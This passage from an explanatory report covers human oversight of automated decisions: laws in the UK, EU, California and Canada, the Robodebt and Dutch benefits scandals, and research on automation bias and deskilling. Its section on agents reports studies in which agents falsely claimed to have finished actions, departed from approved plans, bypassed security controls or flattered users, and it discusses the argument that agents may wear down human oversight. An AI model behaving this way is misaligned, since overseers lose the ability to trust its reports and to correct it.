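The UK has already made a change of this kind by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles allow most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British benefits office therefore has more freedom than an Irish one to let a system refuse an ordinary claim and have a caseworker look at it only if the applicant complains.

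### A duty to make oversight possible

Article 22 does not apply when a person genuinely makes the decision, even if the system's advice is bad. The EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits.

Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

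- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other features, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

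The duty concerning automation bias is weaker than it looks. A caseworker can know that people trust software too much and still miss a payslip that the software left out, and experiments on oversight give little reason to think that awareness alone is enough. The ability to override a decision is also of little use if she has two minutes for each claim. Article 14 mostly regulates the design of the system, but her manager controls how many claims she has to review.

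None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU reached a provisional agreement on fixed new dates on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and adopted the amendments on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

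### California's ban on firing by AI alone

California's rule is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on the system "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. In making the decision, the employer may not use output that it cannot corroborate or that its reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

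The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person confirmed the result, and must give contact details for someone who can answer questions. The employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. He called it "overly broad" and objected that it required notices even from businesses using harmless tools, according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025). That version would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Under the new law, an employer can still let software reject a job applicant without anyone reading the application,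 unless another rule forbids it.

One weakness of the duty to corroborate is that the reviewer may use the same data as the system instead of personnel files or witness interviews. Suppose a warehouse's system recommends firing a man because he missed ten shifts. The reviewer counts ten missed shifts in the attendance log and confirms the decision. If the log is wrong because the badge reader at the door was broken, the reviewer has repeated the system's error. An independent check, such as asking the man, could have revealed the fault.

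The law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. Once someone shows in a legal case that an employer used a system for a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This burden of proof helps the employee, but an employer who decides that its reliance was not "primary" sends no notice, so the employee may never learn that a system was used.

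The civil penalty is $500 for each violation, which is a small amount for a large firm. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, so an employer could have to pay more than the civil penalty. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

### Safeguards that increase with impact

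Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, sets different requirements for different decisions. A department that wants to automate a decision fills in a questionnaire, which places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Expected impact | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system |
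| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person |

Other requirements become stricter at higher levels. As first issued, the directive required peer review for systems at level II and above. Level III systems also needed approval from the department's most senior official, and level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending.

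Of these rules, this one comes closest to choosing tasks by how critical and reversible they are. It lets a department automate small decisions without pretending that somebody reviews them. But the level depends on how far ahead the department looks. The effects of underpaying a rent claim by £50 are reversible and brief, so the decision belongs at level I or II. If the shortfall leads to an eviction, the same decision belongs at level III or IV.

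Useful safeguards can also lower a system's level, even if they don't make a decision such as an eviction any easier to reverse. The questionnaire gives the system a percentage score for its impact, and level III starts just above 50. A department that reports enough safeguards, such as consulting experts and testing its data, gets a 15 per cent reduction in that score. A system that scores 55 would then fall below 50 to level II, where no person has to make the decision.

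### Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

The clearest case of a decision reserved for people is the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over it. The commitment is not legally binding, and the two governments created no way to inspect each other's systems, so neither can verify that the other is complying.

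The statement covers the decision itself, but a president deciding whether to launch has only minutes and depends almost entirely on what the warning systems report. If software generates a warning of incoming missiles, the president may draw on it as strongly as the German lender drew on SCHUFA's scores. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the US government went further than the statement by promising to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

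US policy on other weapons reserves much less. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. It allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use. In terms of the ten-level scale, a commander may hand over the final decision about a target as long as people have judged the weapon and the circumstances beforehand.

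### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two scandals show what can happen when a government automates decisions about benefits. Neither involved modern AI, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current systems would be, but they are much better evidence of how public bodies behave once they have a system that saves work.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The benefits agency used it to find people who had earned more than they reported. The agency assessed benefits by the fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a person's total income for the year, so the system divided that total by 26.

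Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then lost her job, claimed benefits and earned nothing more that year. The system spread her income evenly over the year, counting A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. It therefore calculated that the agency had overpaid her, and she had to prove otherwise, possibly with payslips from years before.

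Staff could have checked by using their power to ask employers for payroll records, and before the scheme they had investigated such discrepancies by hand. The government saved money largely by removing that step. The number of cases reportedly rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In 2021 Australia's Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. The arithmetic worked as designed, so a better algorithm would not have helped unless somebody had asked whether a yearly average could prove a debt.

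The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as having cheated on childcare benefits, mostly in the years up to 2019. From 2013, it used a model trained on past cases to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand.

A human official was involved in the process, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), did not learn why the model had given an application a high score. An official who knew only that a family was rated high-risk could not judge whether the reason was good, and might well mistake an innocent error for fraud.

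Some of the harm came from the way the authority applied the law rather than from the model. It took an all-or-nothing approach, so parents who had failed to pay or document a small part of their own share could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the parliamentary committee that investigated blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

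A rule requiring a human decision would have made a difference in Australia, where the agency had removed the people who used to check, but much less of one in the Netherlands, where an official already reviewed the applications.

### Do oversight rules make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that rules of this sort can do harm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require their involvement to be meaningful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

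1. Oversight rules assume that people can notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it.
2. Experiments and experience suggest that people mostly can't do this reliably.
3. The rules therefore fail to prevent the errors they are meant to prevent.
4. They still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms that they could not otherwise have justified. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who was supposed to be in charge.

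The last step, that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, is the most important, since a useless safeguard that did no harm would only waste money. It is also the hardest to prove, because one would have to know which systems governments would have rejected without the rules. Australia went ahead with Robodebt after removing most human checks, so a government does not always need the reassurance of human oversight. But the argument is plausible for systems that provoke public opposition, because governments can easily answer critics by saying that a person always makes the final decision.

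Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. Before using its system on real claims, the benefits office would have to test whether its reviewers catch the system's errors.

This demand is sensible, and fairly easy to meet if the office has old claims with known outcomes, but applying it only to algorithms would be unfair. Nobody requires the office to prove that its caseworkers decide well, so approval of a system that made half as many mistakes could take years, while applicants suffered from the caseworkers' mistakes. The office should measure how well the system and the caseworkers decide, and publish the results for both.

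Another reply to Green is that a named person is useful even if she is bad at spotting errors, because the person affected can appeal to her. Reviewing a decision on appeal is easier than monitoring a system. A caseworker who goes through 200 decisions doesn't know which are wrong. But when an applicant calls to say that the system counted his brother's wages as his own, she knows where to look, and he can send her evidence that the system never had. The right to contest a decision under European and British law makes such appeals possible, as does the contact person in California's notice.

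This reply counters the claim that human involvement is pointless, but it doesn't show that appeals are enough, because many people never appeal. They may be ill, fear the agency or assume the computer is right. In Australia, hundreds of thousands of people paid debts they did not owe.

Appeals can also succeed without changing anything for anyone else. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals about benefits, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing about them. The scheme continued for more than two years. A right of appeal would protect far more people if an agency that lost on such a point had to reopen every case in which it had applied the same rule.

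## Why do human supervisors miss a system's errors?

An appeal corrects a mistake only after it has reached the applicant, and only if he notices it. To catch mistakes earlier, the benefits office depends on the caseworker who reviews the system's decisions. Under the cost rule, whether a claim is worth delegating could depend on the share of errors she catches. Experiments since the early 1990s suggest that even skilled people can catch only a small share.

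### Attention goes to other work

When a system is usually right, checking its output seldom changes anything. A caseworker who has checked 200 automated decisions without finding a mistake will probably spend the next hour with the people in her waiting room instead. That may be the best use of the hour, but it means nobody is checking when the system makes a mistake.

In a laboratory study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a PC flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20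 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine kept changing.

In the experiment, people who only had to monitor detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because other tasks took their attention. An office that has its reviewer answer the phone between decisions recreates the harder condition. The sessions were short, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a reviewer with no other duties would stay alert all day.

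In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley list three influences on monitoring: workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how conspicuously it displays its state. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior* (2025), Vasta and Biondi describe the findings from driving studies as mixed overall, though they note that in some studies drivers looked away from the road much more often when a partly automated system was on.

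### Rare errors are hard to spot and expensive to look for

Even a reviewer who looks at every case is more likely to miss something rare, because people who nearly always find nothing learn to stop looking sooner. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target object, much as an airport screener searches a bag. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

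Supervisors also get little practice at catching errors. Suppose the system gets one claim in 200 wrong and the caseworker reviews 40 a day. She meets about one error a week, and if she misses it, she may never find out. If the developers improve the system to one error in 2,000, she meets about one every ten weeks.

The office may still do better with the more accurate system, even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of the errors. If a system is wrong on 5 per cent of claims and she catches 80 per cent of the errors, 10 mistakes get through in every 1,000 claims. If the error rate drops to 0.5 per cent and she catches only 30 per cent, three or four get through. But her review then contributes very little, and the office should not count on it if the system suddenly gets worse.

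Checking can also take nearly as long as doing the task. The caseworker has to open the file to discover that a summary leaves out a payslip, and that is most of the work of deciding the claim. At 20 minutes a check and one error in 200 claims, the office pays for about 67 hours of checking for each error she catches, even if she misses none. A manager who notices this is likely to ask her to check faster.

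Checking takes longest where the input is poor. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), a statement on AI in heart scanning, reports that AI tools need more corrections and longer measurement times when the images are only fair or poor. An office that estimates its savings from clean, typical files will therefore overestimate them.

### Missed problems and wrong advice

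Supervisors make errors of omission, when they miss something the system didn't flag, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. The two have somewhat different causes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People who had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid monitored less well than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its recommendations even when other instruments, which they knew to be completely reliable, contradicted it.

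In a later experiment, the same researchers traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission to neglecting other information and believing that the aid had better judgement. An attentive caseworker can therefore still wrongly refuse a claim because she trusts the software's judgement over her own.

Vaishya and Vaish describe how a language model's fluent, coherent recommendation can make it feel unnecessary to work out an alternative, so the reader relies on it instead of looking at the evidence. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse.

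An AI system can also affect a supervisor's confidence without giving a written explanation. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, then reconsidered after seeing an AI system's output. The reasons trainees gave for changing their rating were split fairly evenly: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was other or unclear. Trainees who kept their rating but changed how confident they felt mostly cited trust in the AI. A trainee can therefore become more confident in a diagnosis without looking at the image again.

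### Are experts immune?

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not eliminate complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment since then, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

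A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms. The table shows how often readers rated mammograms correctly, and how often readers rated a brain scan as unremarkable when the AI had raised a false alarm.

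| Experience | Mammograms, correct advice | Mammograms, wrong advice | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but the most experienced mammogram readers were still wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Wrong advice did not sway the most experienced readers of brain scans at all, though this result rests on only 30 readings per group. The mammogram figures probably overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with correct advice, which may itself have raised accuracy, rather than with radiologists working alone. A hospital is also unlikely to keep using a system that is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

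Warnings don't seem to be enough to stop people from following a system's errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In another experiment, an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases, a problem that a hospital would have missed if it looked only at average performance.

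### More automation, harder recovery

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to see what happens as a system takes over more of a task. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the designs from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of results, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

The average was 0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after it broke down and people had to take over, and −0.29 for awareness of what was going on. More automation therefore tended to improve results while it worked and worsen them when it failed. The harm seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For the benefits office, that is the step from summarising the applicant's income to recommending that the office pay him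 £400.

Correlations between rankings don't show how much worse people did, and the two negative results were barely statistically significant. Taking over after a complete breakdown is also different from spotting one wrong answer among many right ones, since a breakdown is usually obvious. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex workplace, because they consider the behaviour of complex systems essentially unpredictable. The meta-analysis gives the office good reason to test what happens when it adds recommendations, but it is a poor basis for predicting the result.

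### Experiments with language models

Newer trials with language models have had similar results. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with a language model's recommendations. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average and the others 85 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Vaishya and Vaish cite another experiment, by Kücking and colleagues (2026), in which correct AI recommendations helped clinicians and incorrect ones made them less accurate.

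Shaw and Nave (2026) call the extreme form of this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. Their 1,372 participants solved puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong, and could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their results, but wrong answers from the assistant still lowered their accuracy.

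The word "surrender" may make this sound more foolish than it is. On those figures, people do better on average by consulting an assistant that is right more than about 38 per cent of the time. The participants were solving puzzles for a small reward and had little reason to suspect sabotage. Accepting answers unchecked is a much worse policy for a caseworker whose whole job is to find the few that are wrong.

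Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in office and professional jobs, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, and people who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey is sometimes cited as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking at work, but it relied on people's own reports of their effort and didn't test whether they caught errors. Some of them may have thought less because the task was easy and the AI handled it well.

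### What changes with agents

A caseworker who reviews a single recommendation can compare it with the file. But an AI agent that handles a claim over six weeks may search records, write to employers and revise its plan dozens of times. Suppose it asks her to approve a routine-looking letter to an employer, having confused the applicant with another man of the same name nine steps earlier. She would have to know about that mistake to see what is wrong with the letter.

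Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make people worse at overseeing them over time. An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than its user can read them. It also keeps asking for approval, and because most requests are harmless, the user starts to approve them without much thought, a pattern known as approval fatigue. The user then understands less of what the agent has done, so the next request is harder to judge. The skills needed to check the agent's work may also fade.

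The last step in the paper's argument is more speculative. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and nobody has yet shown that this happens with deployed agents. The earlier steps have more support. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

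Mittal and colleagues analysed 163,487 Reddit posts and a study of 73 experienced users, and found 6,623 reports of agents departing from what their users expected. In about 10 per cent of these, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as updating a file. In another 11.5 per cent, it departed from the expected course, often a plan that the user had approved. A supervisor who checks an agent by reading its plan beforehand and its summary afterwards could miss both kinds of error. Because the data are complaints, they don't show how often agents fail.

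The 73 users then read descriptions of such failures and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the kinds of failure they considered more serious as harder to notice. Bypassing a security control had the highest average severity, at 4.24 out of 5. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and the researchers didn't measure whether anybody noticed a real failure. Users may even have rated some failures as serious because those failures sounded hard to notice.

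Users' memories are also a poor guide to failures. When the researchers asked for an example of a failure at the start, only 36 of the 73 users gave a specific one, and nobody mentioned excessive flattery. Yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of excessive flattery said they had experienced it. Users also can't report failures they never discovered. A manager who asks staff what goes wrong with their agents should show them a list of possible failures and have someone compare a sample of the agents' reports with the logs.

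### What improves checking

One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021, along with two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Taken together, the three designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they saw the AI's answer with an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

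The main drawback is the time it takes. If a caseworker decides every claim first, the office pays the full £40 a claim for her work and saves nothing by delegating. If she does this for a random tenth of claims, it costs an average of £4 a claim. Her decisions on that tenth would also give the office an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong, but they wouldn't help catch errors in the other nine tenths.

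Asking people to give reasons can help with both kinds of error. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. The effect depends largely on when people have to give reasons. In the Nevada plan for unemployment claims, the referee has extra work only when he disagrees with the AI, which gives him an incentive to agree. The office could instead ask for one sentence on every large award, naming the document that supports the award. This would take perhaps a minute, but it would achieve little if the caseworker let the system write the sentence.

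Planted errors can give reviewers practice as well as measure the share of errors they catch. Airport security software already inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In the 1993 flight experiment, people watched an automated routine more closely when its reliability varied. This offers some indirect support for planting errors, which might make reviewers more attentive without exposing applicants to a worse system.

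The office would need to plant a fair number of errors. If a caseworker catches 8 of 10, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent, so the office can't tell whether it is above the 54 per cent needed for the £10,000 claims. If she catches 30 of 40, it is probably between 60 and 86 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and someone has to remove any that she misses before a family receives the wrong letter. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, but they warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who fear for their jobs will look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

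Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that displaying a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but did not make the decisions they made with it more accurate. A warning that a claim is doubtful is useful only if the caseworker has relevant information that the system lacks. The confidence figure must also reflect how likely the system is to be right. Overconfidence was one of the most familiar failures in the study by Mittal and colleagues, where 13 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it.

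The most promising remedy for approval fatigue seems to be reviewing fewer cases and choosing them better. Suppose 240 claims arrive each day and 12 of them contain errors. A caseworker who spends two minutes on each claim might catch 40 per cent of the errors, or about five. If she spends ten minutes on each of the 48 riskiest claims, which contain 8 of the errors, and catches 80 per cent of those, she finds six or seven in the same eight hours. If the office picks the 48 at random, she finds only about two. The benefit depends entirely on knowing which claims are likely to contain errors, so she should also check a few that the office considers safe, in case it is wrong about them.

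For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which actions need approval, having software check whatever requires no judgement, and presenting related changes together instead of one at a time. They do not report how much any of these measures improves error detection. One user in the study by Mittal and colleagues used a simpler method. He or she looked at the changes to the files before accepting them and ignored the agent's description.

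### Rejecting correct advice

Supervisors also make the opposite mistake of trusting a system too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists *algorithmic aversion*, or rejecting information because it comes from an algorithm, alongside automation bias. This aversion is one cause of disuse and seems to be common after people have seen a system fail.

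Restricting a warning system to reduce false alarms can be deadly. In 1997 a Korean Air flight hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 people. The airport's radar system could warn controllers when an aircraft was too low, but the US aviation authority had restricted it to reduce false alarms, and it gave no warning. US investigators concluded that the restriction contributed to the accident.

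In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who could not scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 may have scored higher alone than with doctors partly because the researchers wrote better prompts. But at least some doctors probably saw a better diagnosis from GPT-4 and kept their own.

Remedies for automation bias can easily lead supervisors to overturn more correct decisions. Suppose a system gets 95 claims in 100 right, and a caseworker corrects 2 of its 5 errors but overturns 1 correct decision, so 96 claims end up right. Her manager then tells her to be more sceptical. She now corrects 4 errors but overturns 6 correct decisions, leaving 93 right. If the office tested her only on planted errors, it would find that her catch rate had doubled. It should also include claims it knows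 to be correct in the test, and count how many of those she changes.

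## Do experts lose skills when a system does the work?

A caseworker can correct the system's decisions only while she still knows how to decide a claim herself. Bainbridge expected plant operators to lose this kind of skill by watching a machine, and many doctors now worry that AI will have the same effect on them. Few researchers have tested whether this happens. Most of the useful evidence comes from studies of pilots and of doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and the results conflict.

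### How to tell whether someone has lost a skill

If the benefits office tests its caseworkers' unaided performance before the software arrives and again some months later, it also needs a comparison group, because something else may have changed in the meantime. In an invented example, their unaided accuracy falls from 90 to 84 per cent, while accuracy at an office without the software falls from 90 to 86 per cent over the same months, perhaps because the rules have become more complicated. The software then probably explains only 2 of the 6 percentage points lost.

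A lower score can also come from a habit rather than a lost ability. A caseworker who relies on the software to flag missing payslips may stop looking for them, even when the software is down. To find out which it is, the office could tell her the software will be off for a month and then test her again. A habit should change fairly quickly, but she would probably need practice to regain a lost ability.

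### How skills fade without practice

Psychologists studied how skills fade long before modern AI. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of that research, describes the problem as especially common in the military, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. It also arises with automated systems whose operators rarely need their manual skills.

A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues found that people lost almost no skill within a day of training, but lost more the longer they went without practice. After more than a year, their performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did about as well as someone who had outscored only 8 out of 100 people before the gap.

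Skill faded faster on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and faster on tasks that demand accuracy than on tasks that demand speed. A caseworker who stopped deciding claims would probably still type quickly a year later but might not remember how to treat a self-employed applicant's expenses.

These figures probably overstate how much skill experts lose when they use AI. They come from people who stopped doing a task altogether, often soon after learning it. A doctor who uses AI still examines patients every week, so she keeps practising everything except the part the system has taken over.

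### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and they show a similar difference between physical and cognitive skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested how well pilots flew with different amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and counted how often they strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course. Sometimes the autopilot flew, and sometimes the pilots flew by hand, either following the computer's guidance or using only their instruments.

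*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. With everything switched off, they had to remember where they were, where they were going and where they should have been, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

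Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged while supervising the automation. That is plausible, but the researchers had not tested the same pilots earlier. Some may always have been poor at tracking their position, and pilots who find such work hard may also let their minds wander more.

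Hand-flying skill may fade too if pilots use it rarely enough. A 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann found that long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew a manual approach less precisely. The study compared different pilots instead of following the same ones over time, so it also cannot show how much skill any of them had lost.

People often cite the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as an example of lost flying skill. The Airbus was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals probably blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

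The French accident investigators listed the pilot's inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to diagnose the stall among the causes. But they found that the crew had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings at that height. They also cited the lack of a clear display showing that the speed readings disagreed, and on-screen guidance that may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

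The accident is good evidence that a crew can be unprepared to take over from automation, but it is weak evidence of deskilling. The investigators did not show that these pilots could once handle such an emergency and lost the ability by relying on automation. Given the missing training, it is at least as likely that they never had the ability.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The main evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI tools help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

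Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The tool then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the endoscopists could not reserve it for difficult patients.

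The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If adenomas were equally common among patients in both periods, the endoscopists missed them in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before.

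The fall varied a lot between the centres. The later figures in this table follow from the counts that Budzyń and colleagues published.

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The two centres that started highest fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean. A centre that has an unusually good autumn will probably do less well in winter, even if nothing else changes. That could explain why those two centres fell most, but it doesn't explain the fall in the average well, because the centres were in the study because they belonged to a larger trial, not because they had scored well.

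The study cannot settle whether AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of similar centres that went without AI over the same winter. Workload is one alternative explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the busier schedule could have left doctors more rushed or more tired. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which would have helped to test this.

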